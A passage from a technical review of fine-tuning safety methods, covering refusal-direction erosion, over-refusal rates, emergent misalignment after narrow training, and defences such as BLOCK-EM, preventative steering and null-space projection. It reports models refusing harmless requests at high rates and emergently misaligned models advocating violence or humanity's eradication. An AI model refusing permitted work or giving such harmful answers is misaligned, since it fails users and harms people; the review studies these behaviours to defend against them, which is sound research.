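|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1.000 |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 |
| Mistral, written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 1.000 |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 0.891 |
| Llama, written answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.827 |
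| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 0.995 |

In both models, training on written answers turned the direction slightly further than training on the tasks alone, but had the opposite effect on safety. Shrinkage doesn't explain the difference either. Multiplying each average cosine by the average length of the new difference vector gives a rough estimate of how much separation remains along the original direction. For Mistral, this was about 53% after training on the tasks alone and 61% after training on written answers. For Llama, the figures were 78% and 75%.

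Training on refusals can apparently give the model another way to refuse. Removing the refusal direction from the original Llama eliminated 69% of its refusals. After the model was trained on written answers, recomputing the direction and removing it eliminated only 6%. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that after researchers had edited refusal out of a model, ordinary fine-tuning restored much of it without reversing the edit to the weights.

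A model can therefore refuse without keeping its original refusal direction. It is less clear whether keeping the direction is enough to preserve refusal. Distillation preserved both the direction and roughly the original behaviour, but it acts on the outputs, so the stable direction may be a by-product. Mistral's original behaviour also included complying with about half of harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning probably weakens refusal partly by shrinking the reading, but a stable direction is poor evidence that a model is safe.

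### The missing test for over-refusal

None of the three studies that introduced the methods used a benchmark for over-refusal. This omission matters most for ProCon with safety examples, because training on such examples made Mistral refuse 66.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on difficult safety data raised its refusal rate on similar requests from 20–22% to 74–84%. ProCon used a much smaller proportion of safety data, so it may increase such refusals less.

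Preserving a model's original refusal behaviour can also preserve its tendency to refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 originally refused 72.4% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, and ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 11.1%. A method that kept the model's refusals of harmful requests could easily have kept these mistaken refusals too.

Task accuracy would not reveal over-refusal. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral's average programming scores after training all fell between 53.2 and 54.1, while its over-refusal ranged from about 4% to 66%. In a version that combined written answers with distillation, raising the share of harmless examples among the safety examples from 30% to 50% reduced Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

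## Can fine-tuning be stopped from strengthening an unwanted trait?

Fine-tuning can weaken a behaviour worth keeping, such as refusal, but it can also strengthen a harmful trait that the model barely showed before. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered after training GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model went on to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

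Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusal, which makes a model comply with more harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers even to people who did not ask for anything harmful. Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if the prompt and the harmful content both lie outside the subject of the training data and the model has not simply become less capable.

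*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on wrong answers causes misalignment, as insecure code does. The answers covered health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, with 6,000 examples in each. Correct answers did not cause misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused it. The SAE latent that most strongly controlled the behaviour seemed to represent a "toxic persona", and it was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. They explain this as narrow training strengthening a character the model could already represent, which then appears everywhere. If a few features represent the character, it might be possible to teach the narrow task while suppressing those features.

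Rates of emergent misalignment are hard to compare between studies. Another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the resulting rate depends on the judge, the thresholds and the choice of questions, of which there are sometimes fewer than ten. Two models with the same rate can also misbehave in different ways. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more informative than the percentages alone.

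### How BLOCK-EM selects latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to prevent emergent misalignment by restraining 20 SAE latents during training. To find these latents, they need a model that is already broadly misaligned, so they fine-tune a copy of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They apply an SAE with about 131,000 latents to the output of layer 20 of 32. They then select latents in three stages, following the usual order of screening by activity and then testing by intervention.

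**Stage 1: change in activation.** Both models process 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour. For each latent k, the researchers average its activation over all tokens and prompts and compute

Δ_k = (average activation in the misaligned copy) − (average activation in the original)

They keep the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.

**Stage 2: steering at a fixed strength.** Steering adds a multiple of the latent's dictionary direction d_k, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state of every token at layer 20:

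h′ = h + α s d_k

Here s is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, about 14.9, and α sets the strength. The researchers steer the original model in the direction the latent moved, with α at 0.7 times the sign of Δ_k, and record how much misalignment rises. They steer the misaligned copy the opposite way, at a strength of 0.4, and record how much misalignment falls. The latent's score is the sum of the rise and the fall. If steering raised misalignment in the original from 0% to 10% and lowered it in the copy from 40% to 25%, the latent would score 25 points. The 40 highest-scoring latents from each group advance to the next stage.

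The third stage steers each latent at its strongest usable level. Some latents need stronger steering than others, but steering too strongly can make any model's output incoherent. The researchers therefore try strengths from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and use the largest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. They rank the latents by their effects at that strength and keep the best 20. For their main experiments, they required each latent to have some effect in both directions but ranked the latents only by how much they reduced misalignment in the misaligned copy. They saw no meaningful difference between this rule and the combined score.

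### A penalty that works in one direction

Training then starts again from the original model, with a frozen copy of it running on the same inputs. The 20 latents fall into two groups. K⁺ contains those that rose when the model became misaligned and K⁻ those that fell. The loss is L_task + λL_block, where

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ_{k in K⁺} max(0, z_k,new − z_k,old)² + Σ_{k in K⁻} max(0, z_k,old − z_k,new)² ]

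and z_k is the activation of latent k. Suppose a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the frozen copy. If training raises it to 5, the penalty is 9. If training lowers it to 1, the penalty is zero, whereas an ordinary anchor would charge 1. The penalty therefore leaves the model free to become less misaligned than it was.

The signs matter because some latents seem to work against misalignment. If such a latent were put in K⁺ by mistake, the penalty would discourage fine-tuning from strengthening it, which would help, but still allow fine-tuning to weaken it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu assigned the same 20 latents to the two groups at random, the method became much less effective. Restraining only K⁺ or only K⁻ was also less effective than restraining both, so fine-tuning appears to cause misalignment both by strengthening some features and by weakening others.

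### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The models in these experiments were fine-tuned on incorrect financial advice. A model succeeded if it learned to give such advice but behaved normally elsewhere. This goal is artificial, but it makes the intended learning easy to distinguish from the unwanted learning. Two judge models graded the answers to 29 prompts that had not been used to choose the latents.

The original model gave no misaligned answers on these prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of its answers were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21%. The model produced almost no incoherent output and was about as successful at giving bad financial advice as it was after ordinary fine-tuning. With λ at 100,000, the rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent, a category that also includes off-topic and absurd answers.

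Using the 20 latents from the finance experiment also reduced emergent misalignment when the training data came from other subjects, such as health, law or vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, averaged over six domains, emergent misalignment fell by 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. In-domain adherence, the share of answers that gave the bad advice the training data called for, fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The abstract slightly overstates the result by reporting no degradation in quality or task performance.

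Transfer between subjects makes the method more practical, because a developer doesn't need to misalign a model on every new dataset before training on it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B and again found large reductions in misalignment, with moderate drawbacks.

A larger set of 42 latents, pooled from several misaligned models, seems to have worked even better. At λ = 10,000, the model became more likely to give the bad advice it was trained to give, while emergent misalignment fell by at least 95%. The size of the increase in bad advice is uncertain because it is 40% in one passage and 25% in another for the same setting.

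Some of the penalty's side effects come from the layers after the blocked one. The penalty at layer 20 affects only the weights up to that layer, while layers 21 to 32 are trained on the task loss alone and can partly undo its effect. When the researchers froze those later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its no-penalty level even at λ = 50,000. Freezing did not impair task learning. It probably worked well here because the penalty controls part of the frozen layers' input.

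### Was it these latents that mattered?

A penalty on 20 latents might reduce misalignment merely by restraining training in general. To check, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized 20 random latents instead, and misalignment did not fall. This is a fairly weak test, since random latents are inactive on most inputs. A better comparison penalized the 20 latents whose activation changed most during fine-tuning, as measured in Stage 1 and chosen without steering tests. This reduced misalignment, but by less than penalizing the original 20 did, so the causal tests in Stages 2 and 3 were worth doing.

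Misalignment also fell as the number of restrained latents grew from 1 to 20, with an especially sharp drop at around 13. The eleventh through thirteenth latents had little effect when restrained alone, which suggests that the drop came from restraining enough latents together.

Blocking latents in the final layer worked much less well than blocking them in layer 20, perhaps partly because the final-layer SAE had been trained on a different version of the model. Safety Bottleneck Regularization, by contrast, worked best in the last layer, probably because it fixes the whole hidden state there rather than just 20 latents.

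### Comparison with other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives:

- KL regularisation penalises differences between the next-token probabilities of the trained model and those of the original. It constrains outputs and leaves hidden states free.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts, then removes it after training.
- Preventative steering adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the hidden states during training, then removes it.
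- Test-time steering leaves training alone and subtracts such a direction when the finished model runs.

They ran each method at several strengths and averaged the results over six domains. When the methods did similarly well on the task, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment the most. KL regularisation typically lowered task performance more for the same reduction in misalignment.

Researchers disagree about what this comparison shows. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call their test stringent because the task to keep and the behaviour to prevent are both harmful, so learning one conflicts with preventing the other. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inoculation Adapters* that such tests unfairly favour some methods. If the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted behaviour is its generalisation, any method that limits generalisation looks good. But developers usually want what a model learns to generalise.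 For example, a model trained to reason carefully about contracts should reason carefully about other things too. Riché and colleagues therefore pair two traits that both generalise, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment, and test whether a method can let one spread while stopping the other.

BLOCK-EM has not passed a test like that. The results with wrongly signed latents and with the latents that changed most show that its effect depends on which features it restrains, so it does more than limit learning in general. But they don't show that a useful habit learned from the same data would still spread to new subjects.

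### Why misalignment comes back

These results all come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, it reached about 32% after two passes. They considered three explanations for this return.

**Dictionary drift.** Fine-tuning may change what the SAE's latents mean. If so, the penalty would restrain 20 directions that no longer correspond to the features it was meant to hold down. The researchers found that the old SAE reconstructed the new hidden states with stable accuracy throughout. This makes large drift less likely, but an SAE can reconstruct hidden states well even if the model has begun to use some of the SAE's directions differently.

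The penalty does not act on layers 21 to 32, so they might bypass it by learning to produce misaligned answers from a hidden state that looks normal at layer 20. To test this, the researchers froze those layers and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so it did not require changes in the later layers.

The 20 latents may cover only some of the directions at layer 20 that can lead to misalignment. With enough training, earlier layers could learn to use the others. Several experiments support this explanation.

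The most direct experiment uses activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one model with the corresponding hidden state from another. The researchers ran the model in which misalignment had returned and, at each token it generated, replaced the hidden state at layer 20 with the original model's hidden state for the same text. All later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. Misalignment fell to zero, no answers were incoherent and only 2% were refusals. The cause of the misaligned answers must therefore have been present in the hidden state at layer 20.

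They also ran the three-stage selection again on this model and found 20 new latents at layer 20 that could control its behaviour. These were weaker than the original latents, averaging a steering score of 14 points compared with 24. Training again with a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower at every stage of the long training but did not eliminate it.

During the long training, the penalty stayed close to zero, but the behaviour returned anyway. This is a serious problem for using the penalty as a warning sign, because it doesn't rise when the behaviour returns in a way it doesn't measure.

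Even with a near-zero penalty, the same 20 latents could stay low on financial advice and rise on other prompts. The penalty covers only the answers in the training data, which are bad financial advice, while the misaligned answers appear on other prompts. The patching experiment replaces the entire hidden state, so its results fit both this explanation and the use of new latents. Measuring the original 20 latents on the evaluation prompts would separate the two. The benefit of the larger set suggests that new latents account for at least part of the misalignment's return.

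### Preventative steering

Blocking tries to stop a reading from rising, whereas preventative steering raises it artificially during fine-tuning. This makes the weights less likely to change in ways that raise the reading themselves. The method comes from a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up).

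*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a vector v that represents a trait. A model answers the same questions twice, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions not to. A judge model removes the answers that don't match their instructions. The vector v is the model's mean activation over the remaining answers with the trait minus its mean activation over those without it.

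During fine-tuning, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state of every token at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + εv

After training, it removes the vector and leaves the new weights as they are.

A simplified example shows why steering a model toward a bad trait during fine-tuning can protect against that trait. Let r be the model's own reading along the trait direction, which starts at 1, and suppose the training data are easiest to predict when the total reading is 3. Ordinary training minimises (r − 3)² and so raises r to 3. If steering adds 2, the total is already 3, so training leaves r at 1. If steering adds 4, the total is 5, so training lowers r to −1. In that last case, the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start once the researcher removes the steering vector.

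Grant and colleagues measured this pressure while training Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. They computed the cosine similarity between the trait direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the hidden state. Without steering, the similarity averaged 0.012, so training was pushing the reading up. Steering at ε = 2 reversed the push, changing the average to −0.021. These values are small because the gradient has components in thousands of other directions. After training with steering, the model's own reading was 7.0 below the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised it by 5.7.

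The vector's content also matters. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

The push along one direction doesn't fully explain how the model learns the trait. In another experiment, without any steering, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient that lay along the trait direction at every layer. The model became about as malicious as before, scoring 89.6 out of 100 compared with 90.0. When they reversed that part of the gradient wherever it pointed towards the trait, the score fell to 0.5. Removing the pressure along this direction was not enough because the model could learn the trait through other directions, so training had to push against the trait. BLOCK-EM's penalty pushes back only after a latent has moved beyond its original value, which may be one reason its protection wears off.

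These gradient experiments ran for one pass through the data. Forcing the gradient's direction for longer made the model incoherent, so the method is useful for studying the mechanism but is not a practical defence.

### What else the vector suppresses

Steering can also prevent a model from learning things it should learn. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters, with the capitals representing a harmless habit the model should learn. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a malice score of 91.9 and text that was 99.4% capitals. Steering reduced the malice score to 37.5, but it also reduced capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals, so the steering vector was affecting more than malice.

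Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues made a wider comparison in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on four datasets: insecure code, and harmful legal, medical and security advice. The figures below are averages over the four, each from a single run. "Outside the subject" is the rate of emergent misalignment, which should be low. "Within the subject" is the rate of harmful answers the data taught, which should stay high if the model is still learning its task.

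| Training | Misaligned outside the subject | Misaligned within the subject |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| KL regularisation | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

LDIFS, which penalizes changes to hidden states and worked well for CLIP, had no effect at the strength chosen here. Preventative steering nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but it also made the model learn the task less well on three of the four datasets, all except insecure code.

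The method in the last row of the table gave the best combination of results. The researchers added ordinary instructions and answers to the training data, equal to 5% of the original examples. They chose ones that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. This method doesn't require choosing a direction. It produced more incoherent answers than steering, but fewer than training with no defence.

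KL regularisation and preventative steering each interfered with a different harmless task. One task was arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three altered versions, but with KL regularisation it scored only 0% or 1%. Preventative steering did no harm on this task, but it prevented the model from improving in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with a weak malice vector accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38.3%. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it has generated itself, and here it generated them with the vector in place but was tested without it.

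In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training had ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts to 93% but also made it hallucinate more on other questions. Steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, whether applied during fine-tuning (preventative steering) or only when the finished model ran. Accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering only in the finished model. Preventative steering also left MMLU scores almost unchanged, which Chen and Arditi took as evidence that it does little damage to a model's other abilities.

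### Supplying the trait in other ways

Inoculation prompting supplies the trait during training with an instruction instead of a vector. This works only if the model will follow the instruction, so a model that refuses to produce hate speech when asked can't be inoculated against it this way. Riché and colleagues also found that the trait can survive and reappear later in response to prompts that resemble the original instruction, including ones that negate it.

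Researchers have proposed a third option, the inoculation adapter. They first train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real task. Because the frozen adapter already produces the trait, there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They keep only the second adapter. In one experiment, the training data was French text in a cipher that the model had never seen, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without learning the cipher. All versions of the inoculation adapter achieved this, but the model still learned the cipher with inoculation prompting.

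Across nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more also tended to lose more of the wanted one. The adapters had the best average trade-off, followed by inoculation prompting and preventative steering, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better the adapters were. KL regularisation did worst overall, which fits the argument that narrower tests make it look better than it is.

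### An audit of effects on refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether preventative steering changes how often models comply with harmful requests, which capital letters and MMLU scores do little to measure. They trained three chat models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching persona vector at a single layer. The strength c ranged from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3.

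Their main measure was attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table gives the results for hallucination, along with the range of MMLU scores that they report for each model:

| Model | Attack success, c = 0 | Attack success, c = 3 | Hallucination, c = 3 | MMLU range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
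| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

The vector was supposed to reduce hallucination, but it had a much larger effect on refusal. Most of the fall in attack success had already happened by c = 1.25, but hallucination was still above 96% in every model at that point. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at c = 2.25 and then rose again.

The MMLU scores would not have shown this. Tang and colleagues say that MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep of c, but the Llama range spans 4.9 points. Both can be true only if that range combines the separate sweeps for hallucination and sycophancy.

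Hallucination itself fell surprisingly little in the audit, given that Chen and Arditi had brought it back to its original level at a strength of 1.25. However, they added vectors at every layer and trained on true facts, while the audit used one layer and data chosen to encourage hallucination. Grant and colleagues, who also steered a single layer, saw a similarly small drop in the hallucination score, from 99.3 to 86.0.

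Part of the fall in attack success may be the repair of earlier damage. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after training on hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data. For the smaller Qwen model, the figures were 72% and 20%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had eroded refusal and that steering counteracted this. Alternatively, steering may have made the models more reluctant to answer in general. Hallucinating involves answering when the model should hold back, so steering against it could also make the model decline more often. The audit measured only responses to harmful requests, so it can't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones.

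Steering worked less well on the unsafe prompts from XSTest. Compliance with them levelled off at about 25% to 30% in Qwen2.5-7B and 37% to 43% in Qwen2.5-14B, even as attack success on HarmBench approached zero. Steering had restored refusal for only some kinds of harmful request.

For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 20% to 14% and compliance rose slightly. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success ended at 48%, where it had started, and compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or no different.

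Each of these figures comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals. Every change in the sycophancy experiments is smaller than the largest difference that Cao and colleagues found between repeated runs. Hallucination fell by 39 to 85 points across all three models, so those drops are much less likely to be due to chance.

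## How can weight updates be made to leave chosen inputs unaffected?

Null-space projection removes from each weight update the part that acts on a chosen set of inputs, so a layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same however long training lasts. A penalty, by contrast, lets training change those outputs if doing so improves task performance enough. Projection's guarantee is exact, but it covers only the chosen inputs, and a model in use mostly receives other inputs.

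### The projection and its guarantee

Suppose the columns of a matrix K are a layer's protected inputs. If training adds an update D to the layer's weights W, the outputs for those inputs change by DK, so they stay the same exactly when DK = 0. Each row of D changes one output number, so every row must be at right angles to every protected input.

Ordinary training rarely produces such an update. The method therefore needs a matrix P that turns any update D into an acceptable one, DP. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) build P from KKᵀ, whose size depends on the length of a hidden state and not on the number of protected tokens. If u is a unit eigenvector of KKᵀ with eigenvalue λ, then

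λ = uᵀKKᵀu = ‖Kᵀu‖²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared readings of all protected inputs along u. If λ is zero, all those readings are zero, so u is at right angles to every protected input. Collect the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalue as the columns of a matrix Û and set

P = ÛÛᵀ

Since ÛᵀK = 0, we get PK = 0, so DPK = 0 for any D. Of all the updates that map K to zero, DP is the closest to D in squared distance.

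This argument assumes that the layer still receives its original inputs. The assumption holds if every layer that changes has its own projection. The first of these layers receives the same inputs as before, and its projected update leaves its outputs on the protected prompts unchanged. The next layer therefore also receives its original inputs, and so on through to the final output. But if training changes even one layer without a projection, later layers receive inputs that their projections do not cover.

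In a language model, K needs a column for every token of every protected prompt, because attention moves information between tokens. The update then leaves the model's scores for the first token of its answer unchanged. This guarantee covers the rest of the answer only if K also includes the answer's tokens.

Suppose the only protected input is (1, 1, 0), and training proposes adding (2, 0, 1) to one row of weights. KKᵀ has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1, 0) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rows of P are (½, −½, 0), (−½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the projected row is (1, −1, 1). The table shows how much each version changes the layer's output:

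| Input | Original update (2, 0, 1) | Projected update (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Similar but unprotected, (1, 0.9, 0) | 2 | 0.1 |
| From the new task, (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The projection reduces the intended change for the task input by a third, because that input overlaps with the protected one. Training can restore the full change by enlarging the projected update by half, but this also increases the effect on the unprotected input by half, to 0.15.

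### Where practice departs from the proof

A few hundred prompts can contain more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so KKᵀ may have no eigenvalues of exactly zero. Niu and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below 5 × 10⁻⁴ as zero, which means the outputs on protected inputs can change slightly. The sum of the squared changes over all protected inputs is at most the cut-off times the squared size of the update. In experiments, lowering the cut-off preserved more of the protected abilities but left less freedom to learn.

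Protecting more inputs also reduces how much the layer can learn. If we also protect (0, 0, 1) in the example above, the projected row becomes (1, −1, 0), and its effect on the task input falls from 2 to 1. Protecting (1, 0, 0) as well makes P zero, so the layer cannot learn anything. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected samples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but gained less from the new training.

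For an input x outside the protected set, the output changes by DPx. This change is small if x is close to a linear combination of protected inputs, but the proof doesn't bound it when x is far from any such combination.

The optimiser can also turn a gradient that preserves the protected output into an update that changes it. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If it halved the second coordinate of (1, −1, 1), the row would become (1, −0.5, 1) and change the protected output by 0.5. Building P into the layer's computation avoids this, because every update then passes through P.

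### From continual learning to knowledge editing

The idea comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025), a review, describes several early versions. Gradient Episodic Memory stores examples from old tasks and uses them to constrain new gradients. Orthogonal gradient descent (unrelated to orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates weights) makes each new gradient perpendicular to the gradients from old tasks, but it must store those gradients. Later methods store a basis for a layer's inputs instead.

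*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) shows why the inputs are enough. For a linear layer with a squared-error loss, the gradient over n examples is

δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

where xᵢ is an input and δᵢ the error on it. Every row of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If the new task's inputs are at right angles to the old ones, ordinary gradient descent already leaves the old outputs alone. If every new input is a combination of old ones, the projected gradient is zero and the layer learns nothing. Projection is useful between these extremes, and how useful depends on how much the two sets of hidden states overlap.

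*AlphaEdit* (2024) applied the projection to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a language model without retraining it. Earlier editors treated a feed-forward matrix as a memory, in which the hidden state for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower acts as a key and the matrix's output supplies the fact. They rewrote the output for one key without protecting the others, so damage built up over many edits. AlphaEdit instead chooses the update by minimising

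‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DPK_p‖² + λ‖DP‖²

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to change, and V₁ holds the outputs those keys should produce. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. P is computed from a separate sample of knowledge to preserve, so preserving that sample is a hard constraint, while changing earlier edits is only penalized. The editor can compute the exact solution directly.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests and largely confirmed the editing results. After 2,000 edits that replaced true facts with false ones, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer 99.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% before. But its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so the guarantee for a sample of knowledge did not cover these related facts.

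When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000. Many edits also weakened general abilities and refusal behaviour in models that were initially capable. The projection matrix comes from one fixed sample, so it is not guaranteed to protect anything the sample left out. Results were also uneven on newer models, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to architectural differences that the editing method does not account for.

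### GuardSpace

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine null-space projection with a special starting point for the LoRA adapter to protect refusal during fine-tuning. They call this method GuardSpace.

To find the starting point, they run 520 harmful prompts through the original model and collect each layer's inputs in a matrix X. They compute C = XXᵀ and factor the product WC into UΣVᵀ. Multiplying by C emphasises what the layer does on harmful prompts, so the components with large singular values in Σ are the ones that matter most there. Multiplying by C⁻¹ then recovers W as a sum of the same components:

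W = UΣVᵀC⁻¹

If C has no inverse, the method adds a small amount to its diagonal until it does. The 128 components with the smallest singular values, which are the parts of the layer that harmful prompts use least, become the initial adapter B₀A₀. The rest of the layer stays frozen.

They build the projection P from the layer inputs on a second set of 520 prompts. During training, the layer computes

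(W − B₀A₀P + BAP)x

At the start, BA equals B₀A₀, so the output is Wx, as in the original model. For a protected input, Px = 0, so the output remains Wx whatever values B and A take later.

The main experiments used 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the share of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Two of the rival methods, Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, and the method of *AsFT* (2025), restrict updates using the difference in weights between a chat model and the base model it came from. These are the results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, trained on the mathematics problems in GSM8K:

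| Training | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| GuardSpace without the projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace with an ordinary LoRA start | 5.2% | 26.2% |

Nearly all the protection came from the projection. Freezing the components that matter most on harmful prompts did little on its own, because the adapter could still add its output to theirs.

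The accuracy comparison is less informative because GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128, while the LoRA and AsFT adapters had rank 8 and covered only two of the attention matrices. The extra capacity may explain some or all of GuardSpace's two-point lead over AsFT.

GuardSpace was safer than AsFT only when the training data contained harmful examples. With clean data, the harmful score was 8.8% for LoRA, 2.4% for AsFT and 2.8% for GuardSpace. With 20% harmful examples, the scores were 60.0%, 20.8% and 2.4%, respectively. Based on these results, a developer who trusts the training data has little reason to prefer GuardSpace over AsFT for safety.

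The protection extended to unseen prompts when the projection used enough examples. With 120 prompts, the harmful score was 24.8%. Above about 220 prompts, it settled at 4% to 6%, and prompts from different collections worked about equally well. Harmful requests therefore seem to share many of the directions that matter for refusal. But K includes every token of each prompt, even ordinary words, so the projection probably also protects much that is unrelated to safety.

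GuardSpace also leaves other abilities unprotected if the prompts do not use them. Gemma 2 9B scored 77.2% on GSM8K before training and 70.2% after training with GuardSpace, compared with 69.8% after plain LoRA. Its harmful score stayed low, at 2.8%, but the projection did almost nothing to preserve its mathematical ability.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at mathematics, coding and other tasks, an effect researchers call the safety alignment tax. NSPO, a method from Niu and colleagues, takes 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code as the inputs to protect, then trains the model to respond safely to harmful requests. Researchers can use a similar projection to remove one capability while protecting the others.

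NSPO trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. NSPO replaces each gradient G with GP and drops the usual KL penalty, which would pull the model back towards its original, less safe answers.

For small enough steps, projection cannot turn a helpful step into a harmful one, because the inner product of the safety gradient G and its projection GP is ‖GÛ‖², which is never negative. If G lies entirely within the protected directions, however, GP is zero and training makes no progress.

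The table compares NSPO on Qwen2.5-7B with two other safety methods. W-DOOR trains the model to refuse while making harmful answers less likely, and BFPO trains it on preferences about both safety and helpfulness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often the model gives harmful answers, and GSM8K and MATH measure mathematical ability.

| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
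| Original model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
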